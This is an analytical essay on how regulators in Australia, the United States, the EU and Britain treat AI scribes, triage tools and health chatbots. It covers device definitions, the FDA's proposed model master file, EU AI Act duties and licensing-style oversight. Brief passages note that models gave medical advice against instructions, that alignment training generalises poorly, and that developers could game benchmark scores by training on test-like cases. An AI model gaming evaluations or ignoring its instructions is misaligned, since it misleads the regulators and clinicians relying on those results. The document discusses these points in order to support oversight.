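*Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, lists a wide range of measures the agency can take, including warning letters, infringement notices, removal from the register, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. The TGA plans to seek voluntary compliance first and escalate if necessary. Duffy spoke of possible action over the next 12 months, so it may not be clear until mid-2027 whether a finding that a scribe is "likely" a device has any consequences for its maker.

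Duffy also said that Australia planned no new legislation, because the existing rules were flexible enough. Harradine still describes the manufacturer's intended purpose as critical. Australia has therefore kept the stated-use approach, but it treats the product's functions as evidence of what the maker intends and has started to collect that evidence itself.

### What American law leaves out

American law also classifies software by function, partly to exempt some of it from device regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded some wellness software and certain decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The FDA relaxed its position on both in guidance it reissued in January 2026.

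Decision support software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that collects signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
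- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

#### A triage aid

Suppose a company sells a triage aid to a telephone service staffed by nurses. A man calls and says his chest has felt tight since breakfast and he is sweating. The nurse enters his symptoms, and a language model recommends an ambulance and lists reasons.

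The software analyses only typed text, not images or signals. If the company let it read the heart trace from the man's watch, that alone would disqualify it from the exclusion. His symptoms and history are ordinary medical information about a patient, which the exclusion allows.

The software advises a nurse, who is a health professional. If the company let callers use the same software themselves on a website, the software would lose the exclusion, because Congress did not extend it to advice for patients. The software recommends only one course of action, which was a problem under the FDA's 2022 guidance, in which the agency expected a set of options. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

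Independent review is a problem for the triage aid. A nurse taking a call about a possible heart attack has little time to examine the software's reasoning, and the FDA says professionals cannot properly review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is urgent. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a plain description of the software's logic and the data behind it. A product maker that rents its model from another company may be unable to provide one. The model can list reasons for its answer, but they may not describe how it reached that answer. The nurse can judge whether the reasons are good but cannot tell whether the model used them.

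This triage aid is therefore probably a device. It probably would not be one if nurses used it only to sort requests for routine appointments and its rankings came with a good enough explanation. The model would still process the same kind of text and rank it in the same way. The difference is the setting, which the maker describes.

Judging a product by what it does means checking, for example, how the version for routine appointments responds when a nurse enters a case of chest pain. If the software rejects the case and directs her to the emergency procedure, the label is accurate. If it ranks the patient among the routine requests, the service has a bad emergency triage tool that is labelled as something else. The statute does not clearly settle this case, because it bases the exclusion largely on the software's intended use.

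Australia's exemption for decision support resembles the American one but has a different effect. A scribe needs no entry on the register if it advises health professionals without replacing their judgement, does not analyse information from another medical device, and displays how it generated each recommendation. But it is still a medical device, and its maker must notify the TGA and meet the other safety requirements. In the United States, software that meets the criteria is not a device. An Australian maker that wrongly judges its product exempt should at least have notified the TGA, which plans to review the products notified as exempt.

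#### Wellness products

The American exclusion for wellness covers software intended to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The FDA also has a policy not to regulate low-risk wellness products, even if they might count as devices. Its 2026 guidance extends this policy to some non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the maker offers them only for wellness, not for managing a disease.

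A conversational product can stop being a wellness product within one exchange. A sleep coach that recommends a regular bedtime is a wellness product. But if a user writes that his wife hears him stop breathing at night, and the coach answers that he probably has sleep apnoea, it has offered a diagnosis, which the company may not have intended. A step counter could not do this because it cannot reply to users.

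People can also believe an exemption is broader than it is. In 2021 Australia excluded some digital mental health tools from device regulation, expecting national standards to cover them. The standards turned out to be voluntary and to apply to services, not products. Harradine reports that the TGA has identified only a few tools that meet all the exclusion's criteria, yet stakeholders still believe it covers all digital mental health tools. In the agency's consultation, 62 percent of respondents said the exclusion was no longer appropriate.

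### When a chatbot gives medical advice

The academic version of the argument extends to chatbots that nobody sells as medical products. In *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation at the Technical University of Dresden, and four colleagues argued that chatbots giving patients or doctors medical advice fall under existing device law in Europe and the United States. They also thought the models of the time could not have won approval, because the models hallucinated and the range of possible questions and answers was too wide for a maker to verify.

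The models of 2023 are out of date, and a claim about what they could not pass is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The legal part of the argument has held up better. If two people type the same symptoms into two products and receive the same advice, it is hard to explain why only one of the products needed approval. General models have since given device-like advice in experiments even when researchers instructed them not to, so whether a product gives such advice does not depend only on what its maker chooses to offer.

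Gilbert's later work moved from the definition to its enforcement. With Oscar Freyer and others, he argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 that applications giving medical advice were already on the market without approval, and that regulators should enforce existing laws while they worked out better ones. They also raised the possibility that regulators were reluctant to act against large technology companies. In 2025 Freyer, Gilbert and colleagues argued that rules written for fixed products with narrow purposes are a poor fit for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. This is a considerable shift, because if the existing categories don't fit, proving that a chatbot belongs in one of them does not show that the review would be any good.

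The main objection is that this argument would make too many products medical devices. A general model can discuss almost any disease, so if everything it can say counts as its function, every chatbot is a medical device. So is the tool that helps a bank's programmers, since it would probably answer a question about chest pain if its maker hadn't blocked such questions. Regulators could not cope with that many devices. Bateson already speaks of regulating "two to three million individual products". Companies might respond by making their products refuse all health questions, and people would lose useful answers about how long a cold lasts or what a word in a hospital letter means. Such a broad definition would also no longer help regulators decide which products to check first.

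This objection defeats the broadest form of the view. A kitchen scale can weigh out a dose of powder but isn't pharmacy equipment, so there has to be some difference between what a product could do and what it is for.

But one can draw that line without going back to the label. If half the buyers of the scale used it for medicines, and the company knew this and added a button marked "dose", few people would still call it a kitchen product. For software, one can likewise ask whether the maker built the function or learned of it and left it in, how often it appears in ordinary use without anyone trying to elicit it, and what happens to a person who relies on it. By these criteria, device law would cover a scribe that regularly adds diagnoses, but not a coding tool that could answer a medical question and is almost never asked one.

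Nobody has yet supplied a convincing number for the frequency threshold. Suppose a scribe adds an unmentioned diagnosis to one note in 500. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would meet one about every 20 working days and might well think of it as an odd slip. But if the same scribe recorded 100,000 consultations a day across the country, it would produce 200 such notes daily, which looks more like an unlicensed diagnostic service. A threshold based on the rate alone would miss this, and one based on the total would count against a product for being widely used. The threshold would also have to account for severity.

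The TGA will soon face this problem because it is planning a review of health chatbots. The reasons Harradine gives include rapidly growing public use and the absence of any regulatory oversight. Her slides quote a news report that one platform told people to stay at home or book a routine appointment in 51.6 percent of cases that needed immediate hospital care. The agency wants medical functions in chatbots removed or registered before supply continues.

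The maker of a scribe with an insights button can easily remove the button. A general chatbot has no separate medical part to remove, because the same model answers questions about chest pain and train times. Its maker would have to get the model to recognise and decline medical questions, including those that start as something else, such as a request for help writing to an employer about a week of dizziness.

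## The view that the underlying model should be reviewed as well

Supporters of this view would review both the finished product and the general-purpose model inside it, because some faults begin in the model and the product maker may be unable to find or fix them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considered in *Safe before sale* (2023) how oversight like the FDA's could work for general-purpose AI models. American law requires drug and device companies to prove safety and efficacy at a series of "approval gates", and gives the FDA the power to see clinical trial results and patient data. Neither the EU nor the FDA goes that far with general-purpose models. The EU requires developers to document their models and to test the largest ones, while the FDA has only suggested a voluntary filing.

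### Faults that many products share

Suppose 40 companies build scribes and triage aids on the same model, and the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in about one consultation in 5,000. If each company tests its product on 500 consultations, each has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the error. Perhaps four companies will see it, and each may dismiss it as a fluke. Someone who could look at all 20,000 test consultations would expect to find about four errors, all in products built on the same model, and would have good reason to suspect the model.

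The example assumes that the error is equally common in every product. That may be wrong, since one company's prompt might suppress an error that another's makes worse. Much of the case for reviewing models and the main objection to it depend on how far faults carry over from one product to another.

A shared model can also weaken a safety check. A hospital might buy a second product to compare each note an AI scribe writes with the recording. If both products run on the same model, the second may miss the mistakes that the first tends to make. The hospital would think the second product was an independent check, and neither product's label would show that they share a model.

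Supporters also point out that product makers know little about the models they rent. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, notes that this can make it hard for the makers to ensure quality and safety.

This ignorance can spoil even a careful product test. Suppose a scribe company tests its product on a public collection of consultations and gets an excellent score. If the developer trained the model on the same collection, the score may partly reflect memorization, and the scribe may do worse with real patients. The company can't rule this out without knowing what was in the training data. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 lists this problem, called data contamination, as a weakness of public test sets.

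Developers often train generative models on datasets so large that they cannot know everything the data contains, as the FDA pointed out in its 2024 paper. A developer can search its data for a particular test set, but it can't give a regulator a full account of what the model was trained on.

Reviewing a model once should also save work. If 40 product makers each had to investigate the same training data, 39 would be repeating work already done. Hall Render expects that a shared file could cut duplicate submissions and make reviews more consistent. But this saves money only on questions with the same answer for every product, such as where the data came from. If each company still has to test its own product on 500 consultations, the total cost may hardly fall.

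### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act (2024) has one set of duties for products, which it terms AI systems, and another for general-purpose models.

The heaviest duties on a product depend on its stated use. Under Article 6, a system can be "high-risk" in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU safety law covers and that needs a certificate from an outside body. Much medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. Or one of the Act's annexes may list the system's stated use, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. A triage aid for emergency calls could qualify either way. A scribe that only writes down what people said would probably not qualify. A maker can also take a listed product out of the category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural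 task.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. Article 10 also sets standards for training data, but a company that rents its model can hardly check by itself whether the data meets them.

Article 25 determines who owes these duties when someone changes a product's purpose. Suppose a supplier sells a general chatbot for office work, and a hospital starts using it to sort emergency patients. The hospital becomes the "provider", the company or body responsible under the Act, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The supplier is no longer the provider, but it must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to rule out those uses in their terms. Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk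 system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on information and technical access.

The duties on a model apply because it is general enough for companies to build into many different products, and they don't depend on a stated use. Article 53 requires the developer to keep two sets of documents. One covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and the authorities can ask to see it. The other is for companies that want to build on the model, and it should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

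The required minimum for the second set is fairly basic. It covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, the kinds and length of input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include evaluation results or known failures. A scribe company could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without them. The developer could reply that they are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

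Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering.

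A product maker that trains a model further on its own data, as some scribe companies do, doesn't usually take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rule of thumb that the product maker takes on those duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

#### The 2026 amendment

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Makers of AI-enabled medical devices therefore have until August 2028 to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though EU device law applies to them in the meantime.

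In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a more lasting change as part of a separate revision of device law. Medical devices would leave the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, and the requirements would then apply to them only through rules made under device law.

Model developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. For now, the Act regulates models more than the high-risk products that companies build on them. The American approach is nearly the opposite, since the FDA reviews devices but places no comparable duties on the developers of the models inside them.

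### Catastrophes and wrong doses

Europe's rules for models give supporters of this view only part of what they want, because the harms that developers must examine under Article 55 are mostly not the ones that worry a hospital. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

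| Possible harm | Model review under Article 55 | Product review under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes | Rarely relevant to the stated use |
| A dosing product recommends ten times too much insulin | Not specifically | Yes |
| A triage aid sends an emergency patient to the routine queue | Not specifically | Yes |
| A scribe that is not a medical device invents a line in a note | Not specifically | Probably not |
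| One model makes the same dosing error in 40 products | Only if it counts as a systemic risk | Each maker looks only at its own product |

Neither review could easily replace the other. A developer that tests whether its model helps with weapons learns almost nothing about whether a telephone service will recognise a heart attack. That depends on the questions the product asks the caller, what the model does with the answers, and how quickly a nurse sees the result. The maker of the triage aid could show that its product refuses to discuss weapons, but anyone who wanted such help could try another product built on the same model.

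Tests of the product and tests of the underlying model probably overlap most on misuse. Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed product tests would include attempts to push a device outside its scope through hostile prompts and emotional manipulation. The model's developer tries similar tricks on the bare model, and the product maker would want to know which ones work before designing its own defences.

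The last row of the table is the most awkward for supporters, because shared faults are their main reason for reviewing models. A regulator could argue either way about whether the Act covers the dosing error. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health that can spread at scale from a model into the products that depend on it. But the risk also has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and confusing milligrams with micrograms shows a lack of capability. In practice, a developer with a limited safety budget will probably spend it on the four risks that the code names.

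The rules cover the ordinary scribe least well. Its stated use is too modest to fall under the high-risk rules, and an invented line about a knee injury is too minor to fall under Article 55. That leaves only the documentation that the scribe's maker receives under Article 53, which need not include anything about how often the model invents things.

### The model master file

The FDA's discussion paper suggests a different way to include the model in the review, through a confidential model master file. The agency already runs a master file programme for medical devices, but using it for general-purpose models would be new.

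Under this procedure, a developer, or a company that hosts models for others, would voluntarily submit a file of information about a model to the FDA. A company that then built a device on the model would ask the developer for permission to refer to the file in its own application. The FDA's reviewers could read the file alongside the application, and the developer would not have to publish the information or show it to the product maker.

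According to Hall Render, the file might include:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- the uses the developer supports
- known limitations and the ways in which the model fails
- results on health care tests, and performance for different groups of patients
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

A medical reviewer would learn more from this list than from Europe's minimum documentation for product makers, especially about failures and groups of patients. But Europe requires developers to provide its documentation, and it goes to the company that builds the product. The American file would go to the regulator, and the maker might learn nothing from it. If the file showed that a model tends to drop the word "not" from long transcripts, the FDA could ask the maker of a scribe-like device to test for it. A maker that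 never applied to the FDA, because its product was not a device, would not learn of the problem this way.

In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the FDA's filings for drug ingredients. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell a drug company its recipe, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

The comparison explains the confidentiality well, but a chemist can predict a lot about how a capsule will dissolve from its recipe, while an engineer who knows a model's architecture and training data can predict much less about what it will write in a patient's record. The file's information on failures would therefore probably be more useful to a reviewer than its information on architecture and training data.

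#### Why the file would not authorise anything

A master file would not clear a model for any medical use, since the FDA regulates devices, not AI as such.

Another, more basic reason is that the FDA approves a drug by weighing its benefits and harms for patients with a particular condition, and a general-purpose model has no particular condition to treat. An approval of "the model" would therefore have to leave out its use, which determines how much its errors matter. The approval gates that the Ada Lovelace Institute describes would have the same problem unless the regulator limited them to dangers that matter in every use.

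#### Why a developer might not file

The FDA seems to doubt that developers will take part. In Question 25 of its paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the agency mentions their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

The developer may have little reason to cooperate. Preparing the file costs money, a leaked list of failures could be embarrassing, and a promise about updates limits how the company can change its model. Most of the benefit goes to the product maker, whose application becomes easier. Medical devices may also be a tiny part of the developer's business.

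Innolitics, which is paid to help companies get devices cleared, suggests that developers could compete on disclosure by publishing this kind of information in their model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. This could work if enough device makers choose models based on what developers disclose. Few companies sell generative devices now, so developers would be competing for a small market.

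The FDA could also encourage developers to produce the file without requiring it. If it asked every device maker for facts that only the developer has, makers would avoid models without a file, and developers who wanted to sell to them would have to produce one. The risk is that the best model for a medical task might belong to a company that doesn't produce a file. The agency would then have to choose between rejecting a good device and accepting that it knows little about the model.

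The agency received more than 500 comments on the whole discussion paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some bear indirectly on the file. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the tools' makers are best placed to evaluate them. This is a good argument for making companies responsible instead of doctors, but it is less helpful for dividing responsibility between the device maker and the model maker, since each can evaluate things that the other can't.

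*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports a split between the industry and some of its users in an earlier consultation. The device makers' lobby AdvaMed maintained that the FDA's existing powers are sufficient for generative products, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

A formal policy on master files may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

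A willing developer might still be able to submit a master file without waiting for a new policy. The FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, according to Covington, before Congress had authorised them. Innolitics reports that when it consulted the FDA in 2024 about a device with a general-purpose model, the agency suggested using the master file programme in its minutes of the consultation.

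### Whether assurance about a model carries over to a product

The main objection to reviewing models is that a model has no fixed behaviour to review. Its output depends on the prompt, the data the product supplies and the conversation so far. A model that gives good results with its developer's test prompts can give bad ones when a product maker writes a worse prompt and feeds in a garbled transcript.

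For example, a reviewer who had asked the bare Qwen3-235B model to summarise physiotherapy sessions would probably not have predicted its refusals in the trial of rehabilitation notes.

A product can also be safer than its model. UpDoc uses a formula to set the insulin dose, so a finding that its language model is very bad at calculating doses would be irrelevant, even if accurate, while a finding that the model often miscopies numbers would be very relevant. Reviewers have to know how the product works to tell which of the model's faults matter.

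Evidence from a developer supports the objection. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

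Suppose a developer trains its model to express uncertainty and reports in a master file that it does so in 95 percent of test conversations. If the training worked only in conversations resembling the tests, the model might still sound certain when a triage product prompts it for a one-line recommendation. A reviewer who relied on the file would then be wrong about the product, even though the reported figure was accurate.

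The statement is more credible because Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem. But it concerns attempts to shape a model's character, and abilities such as reading a blood test or copying a number correctly may carry over better. Anthropic also wrote "often", so the training may sometimes work.

Some of what a model learns in training can carry over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, although the test was very different from the training. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the model's score, but the improvement did not show up in separate audits.

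That last result should worry anyone who plans to rely on scores in a master file. If developers know which health tests the FDA will look at, they can train their models on similar cases, which may raise the scores much more than it improves the products. This is an extrapolation from experiments on misbehaviour in older Claude models, but a regulator would be wise to keep some of its tests secret.

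The objection is also a problem for people who want to test only the finished product. If context can change a model's behaviour, a scribe that does well in a quiet clinic in Boston may do badly in a crowded one in rural Texas, even with the same prompt and model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include model developers, asked the FDA in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to look for performance "under defined intended-use conditions" rather than general competence. The advice is sensible, but someone still has to decide how different two clinics can be before they count as different conditions.

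How well information about a model applies to a product built on it seems to depend on the kind of information. A product's prompt doesn't change where the training data came from or whether the developer trained the model on a certain test set. A product reviewer can use such facts as they are, as long as the product runs the same version of the model.

A model's known failures carry over to products less reliably but are still useful. If a developer has found that its model confuses drug names that sound alike, a scribe company knows what to test and can find out within a day whether its product has the problem. If the product is fine, the company has lost only a day. Relying on the model's good results is more dangerous, because a company that skips the drug-name tests when the developer's model did well on them may put a faulty product on the market. A sensible reviewer would therefore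 use a model file to add tests to the product review but would be reluctant to use it to remove any.

This weakens the cost argument, since much of the expected saving would have come from removing tests. The argument from shared faults is less affected, because it requires only that some faults recur across products often enough to be worth looking for.

An experiment could show how often products built on the same model make the same mistakes. Researchers could give the same 1,000 consultations to ten products that run on one model and record which cases each gets wrong. They would also need to test a few products that run on other models, because some consultations are hard for any model. If products with the same model shared unusual mistakes much more often than products with different models, a list of the model's known failures would be very useful to anyone testing another product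 built on it. If they did not, a master file would be useful mainly for facts about the model's data and version, and the FDA would learn more by spending its time on the products.

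## The view that products should be tested as clinicians are

Someone still has to test the product, however much a reviewer learns about the model, and a conversational product accepts more inputs than anyone can try. Medicine has the same problem with doctors, who can't be tested on every patient in advance. A new doctor sits exams on a small sample of the problems she may meet, treats patients under supervision for some years, and then practises alone while employers and licensing bodies watch for trouble. Several researchers favour treating medical AI products the same way, and the FDA is considering it.

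Sampling can work even when the possible inputs are nearly endless. Suppose testers give a product 1,000 typical cases and find 30 serious errors. The true error rate is then probably between 2 and 4 percent, whether patients could bring a million different problems or a trillion. But the estimate is only good if the test cases resemble those that patients bring. A test of this size can also miss rare errors, since a product that handles all 1,000 cases correctly might still fail once in every 350. Supervision and monitoring give people a chance to catch such errors later.

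### Licences for software

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license AI. Congress was then considering a bill that would let AI systems prescribe medicines without a human's approval. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, device rules work best for a tool that one manufacturer builds for one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. When several companies have each built part of a generative product, nobody is clearly accountable for the result, whereas a licence would at least need a holder.

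Innolitics notes that the FDA's discussion paper cites three other articles. Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue that rules for fixed, narrow products fit AI agents poorly. The other two, both from 2026, propose alternatives.

Bakul Patel, who works on health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard's school of public health published their proposal in *JAMA Health Forum*. AI tools would pass certification exams, work under expert clinicians as trainee doctors do, and go through retraining and recertification (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Patel and Blumenthal describe this as "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism". They leave open whether it would be run by the FDA or by a new public-private board with the power to certify and decertify, and they expect public-private partnerships to pay for it. Google develops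 models that such a board might have to judge, so the board's independence would depend a lot on who funds it.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a more specific proposal in *JAMA*. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI product for the clinic would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for certain tasks in that setting, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. The licence would expire after a year or two. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, fund it with developers' fees and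 make its certification binding on the states.

This licence is narrower than a doctor's, which isn't tied to one clinic. Bergman's reason is that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", so a review of the model alone would miss it. But local supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time. If 1,000 clinics each had to review 200 cases, clinicians would check 200,000 cases handled by the same product, many of them in places short of clinicians. Clinics could probably share some of this evidence, though the more they shared, the less each would know about its own patients.

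Licensing need not be strict either. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a think tank's model bill for American states, would set up a board to issue three classes of licence with four levels of autonomy. The board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do, and would have to give applicants a final decision within 90 days. A company could reasonably prefer this kind of licensing to device review.

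### The FDA's discussion paper

In a paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA borrowed from the way clinicians are assessed but left out licensing. The agency took comments until 19 October on the paper's 26 questions. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and the FDA says it isn't meant to communicate what evidence future applications will need.

#### The risk grid

One axis of the grid shows how independently a software function acts. The function may give information without directing anyone, direct the user to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely alone. The other axis shows how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard for managing device risks that combines the probability of harm with its severity. A wrong output is more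 likely to hurt someone when there is less supervision.

In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin both rank high, although the software only supplies information. Software that acts alone doesn't automatically rank highest. If it prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, it would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

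A maker can't lower a function's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice. The position also depends on who uses the function. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA may treat functions for patients as riskier than functions for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The same output may be riskier for a generalist than for a specialist. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, even software that only reports a measurement can pose a significant risk if its users can't check it.

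Covington points out that the grid doesn't show how much evidence each region requires, or how the regions correspond to the existing device classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

To decide what evidence a product needs, reviewers would have to look at how it works as well as where it falls on the grid. One insulin product might set the dose with a fixed formula, as UpDoc's does, while another lets a language model choose it. Both would presumably have the same position on the grid, because they give the same kind of advice with the same possible harm. But the formula is easy to check, while the language model might give a different dose when a patient rephrases his message.

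#### A triage tool takes the exam

Suppose a health insurer offers its members an app built on a general-purpose model. Members describe their symptoms, and the app tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a day, see one within a week, or look after themselves at home.

The app tells people what to do, and someone having a heart attack could die if it tells him to rest. It therefore ranks high on the severity of a mistake and, among products that only give advice, high on directiveness. A version for nurses might rank somewhat lower, because a nurse can recognise bad advice. A version that called the ambulance by itself would rank higher on independence.

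The FDA proposes ten benchmark elements, and a maker would choose among them based on its product's use and risk. "Benchmarking" here means testing the finished product, away from patients, with well-defined tests that others can reuse. The elements below are the FDA's, as Innolitics lists them, and the tests are invented examples for the app.

| Group | Element | A possible test of the triage app |
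|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | A man complains of heartburn and mentions pain in his arm only in his fourth message |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user begs for the name and dose of an antibiotic |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | The symptoms fit both a pulled muscle and a blood clot |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | A pregnant woman has a severe headache |
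| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | A user writes only that she feels "a bit off" |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | A parent reports a temperature of 101 and gives no unit |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | A user who reads poorly has to explain what the app told him to do |
| Generalisability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Testers enter the same symptoms 50 times in different words and orders |
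| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Users describe the same pain in several dialects |
| Agentic | Planning and acting safely | The app tries to book an appointment and the booking system returns an error |

The agentic tests would apply only to a version of the app that takes actions, such as booking appointments. For the version that only advises, the most important test is probably whether it recognizes emergencies. Testers would check whether and how soon the app escalates, and whether it reassures people too much.

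An app that sends everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would do badly under the FDA's approach because testers would also count unnecessary escalation as harm. If 1,000 people use the app and 20 have an emergency, it sends all 20 to hospital along with 980 people who don't need to go. Those 980 may crowd out sicker patients, pay large bills, or learn to ignore the app. Another version might catch 19 of the 20 emergencies and unnecessarily send 98 of the other 980 people, or 10 percent. Most doctors would probably prefer the second version, but someone has to decide how many unnecessary trips justify catching one more emergency. The answer may differ between a city and a village two hours from a hospital.

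Similarly, the app should decline to choose an antibiotic, but it would also fail the element on scope if it refused to discuss a rash because the user had mentioned a medicine. Testers would need long conversations as well as single questions, because an app that starts by explaining what causes chest pain can end up, ten messages later, telling a user that his own chest pain is nothing to worry about.

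The people who mark the answers should be independent of both the product maker and the model developer. The FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a marker. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether outside organisations could keep secret sets of test cases.

#### From the exam to the clinic

A product that passed its benchmarks would then go through what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. There are five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

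1. Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs the product on records of real patients, with some synthetic cases where records are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment: the product runs in a working clinic, but its outputs don't reach anyone who is giving care.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors present symptoms to the product.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge how it handled real cases, and may or may not know whose work they are judging.
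5. Prospective study: researchers plan a study in advance and follow patients who use the product, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. Two gentler tests, recorded calls and shadow deployment, would suit a tool that reads a nurse's notes, but they work less well for an app that interviews patients itself. A recorded call contains answers to the nurse's questions, so it can't show how the caller would have answered the app's. In shadow deployment, the app can't hold a conversation with the patient because its messages stay hidden. For this kind of app, actors playing patients may be the earliest realistic test.

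Sample size is also a problem. If 2 percent of users have an emergency, researchers need about 5,000 users to observe 100 emergencies. If the app missed five of those, its true miss rate could be from about 2 to 11 percent. Lenz considers the forms of confirmation reasonable and finds precedents for them in other devices, but expects sample sizes and statistics to be the challenge. In the benchmark stage, testers can try the app on thousands of invented emergencies, so it makes sense to measure rare failures there and use real patients mainly to check that the invented cases were realistic.

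The result also depends on what the app has to match. The FDA suggests a reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or a median clinician in practice. If the median nurse misses one emergency in 10 and the app misses one in 15, the app does better than the nurse but may still fail against a panel. The agency also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the product, which may be no care at all at three in the morning. For some products, the FDA would assess the human and the software together. For example, MedTech Dive reports that Aidoc is developing a feature to help draft reports on chest X-rays. A radiologist would presumably correct the drafts, so the signed report is what matters to the patient.

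### Learner plates in Britain

Britain may adopt a similar sequence, in which products first work under supervision and are then permitted to do more. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body, in September 2025. The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026.

The commission proposes staged authorisations, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Health services would first use a new product under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe and effective, the regulator could authorise it more fully. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stage could take place at hospitals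 and other providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls while they gather evidence.

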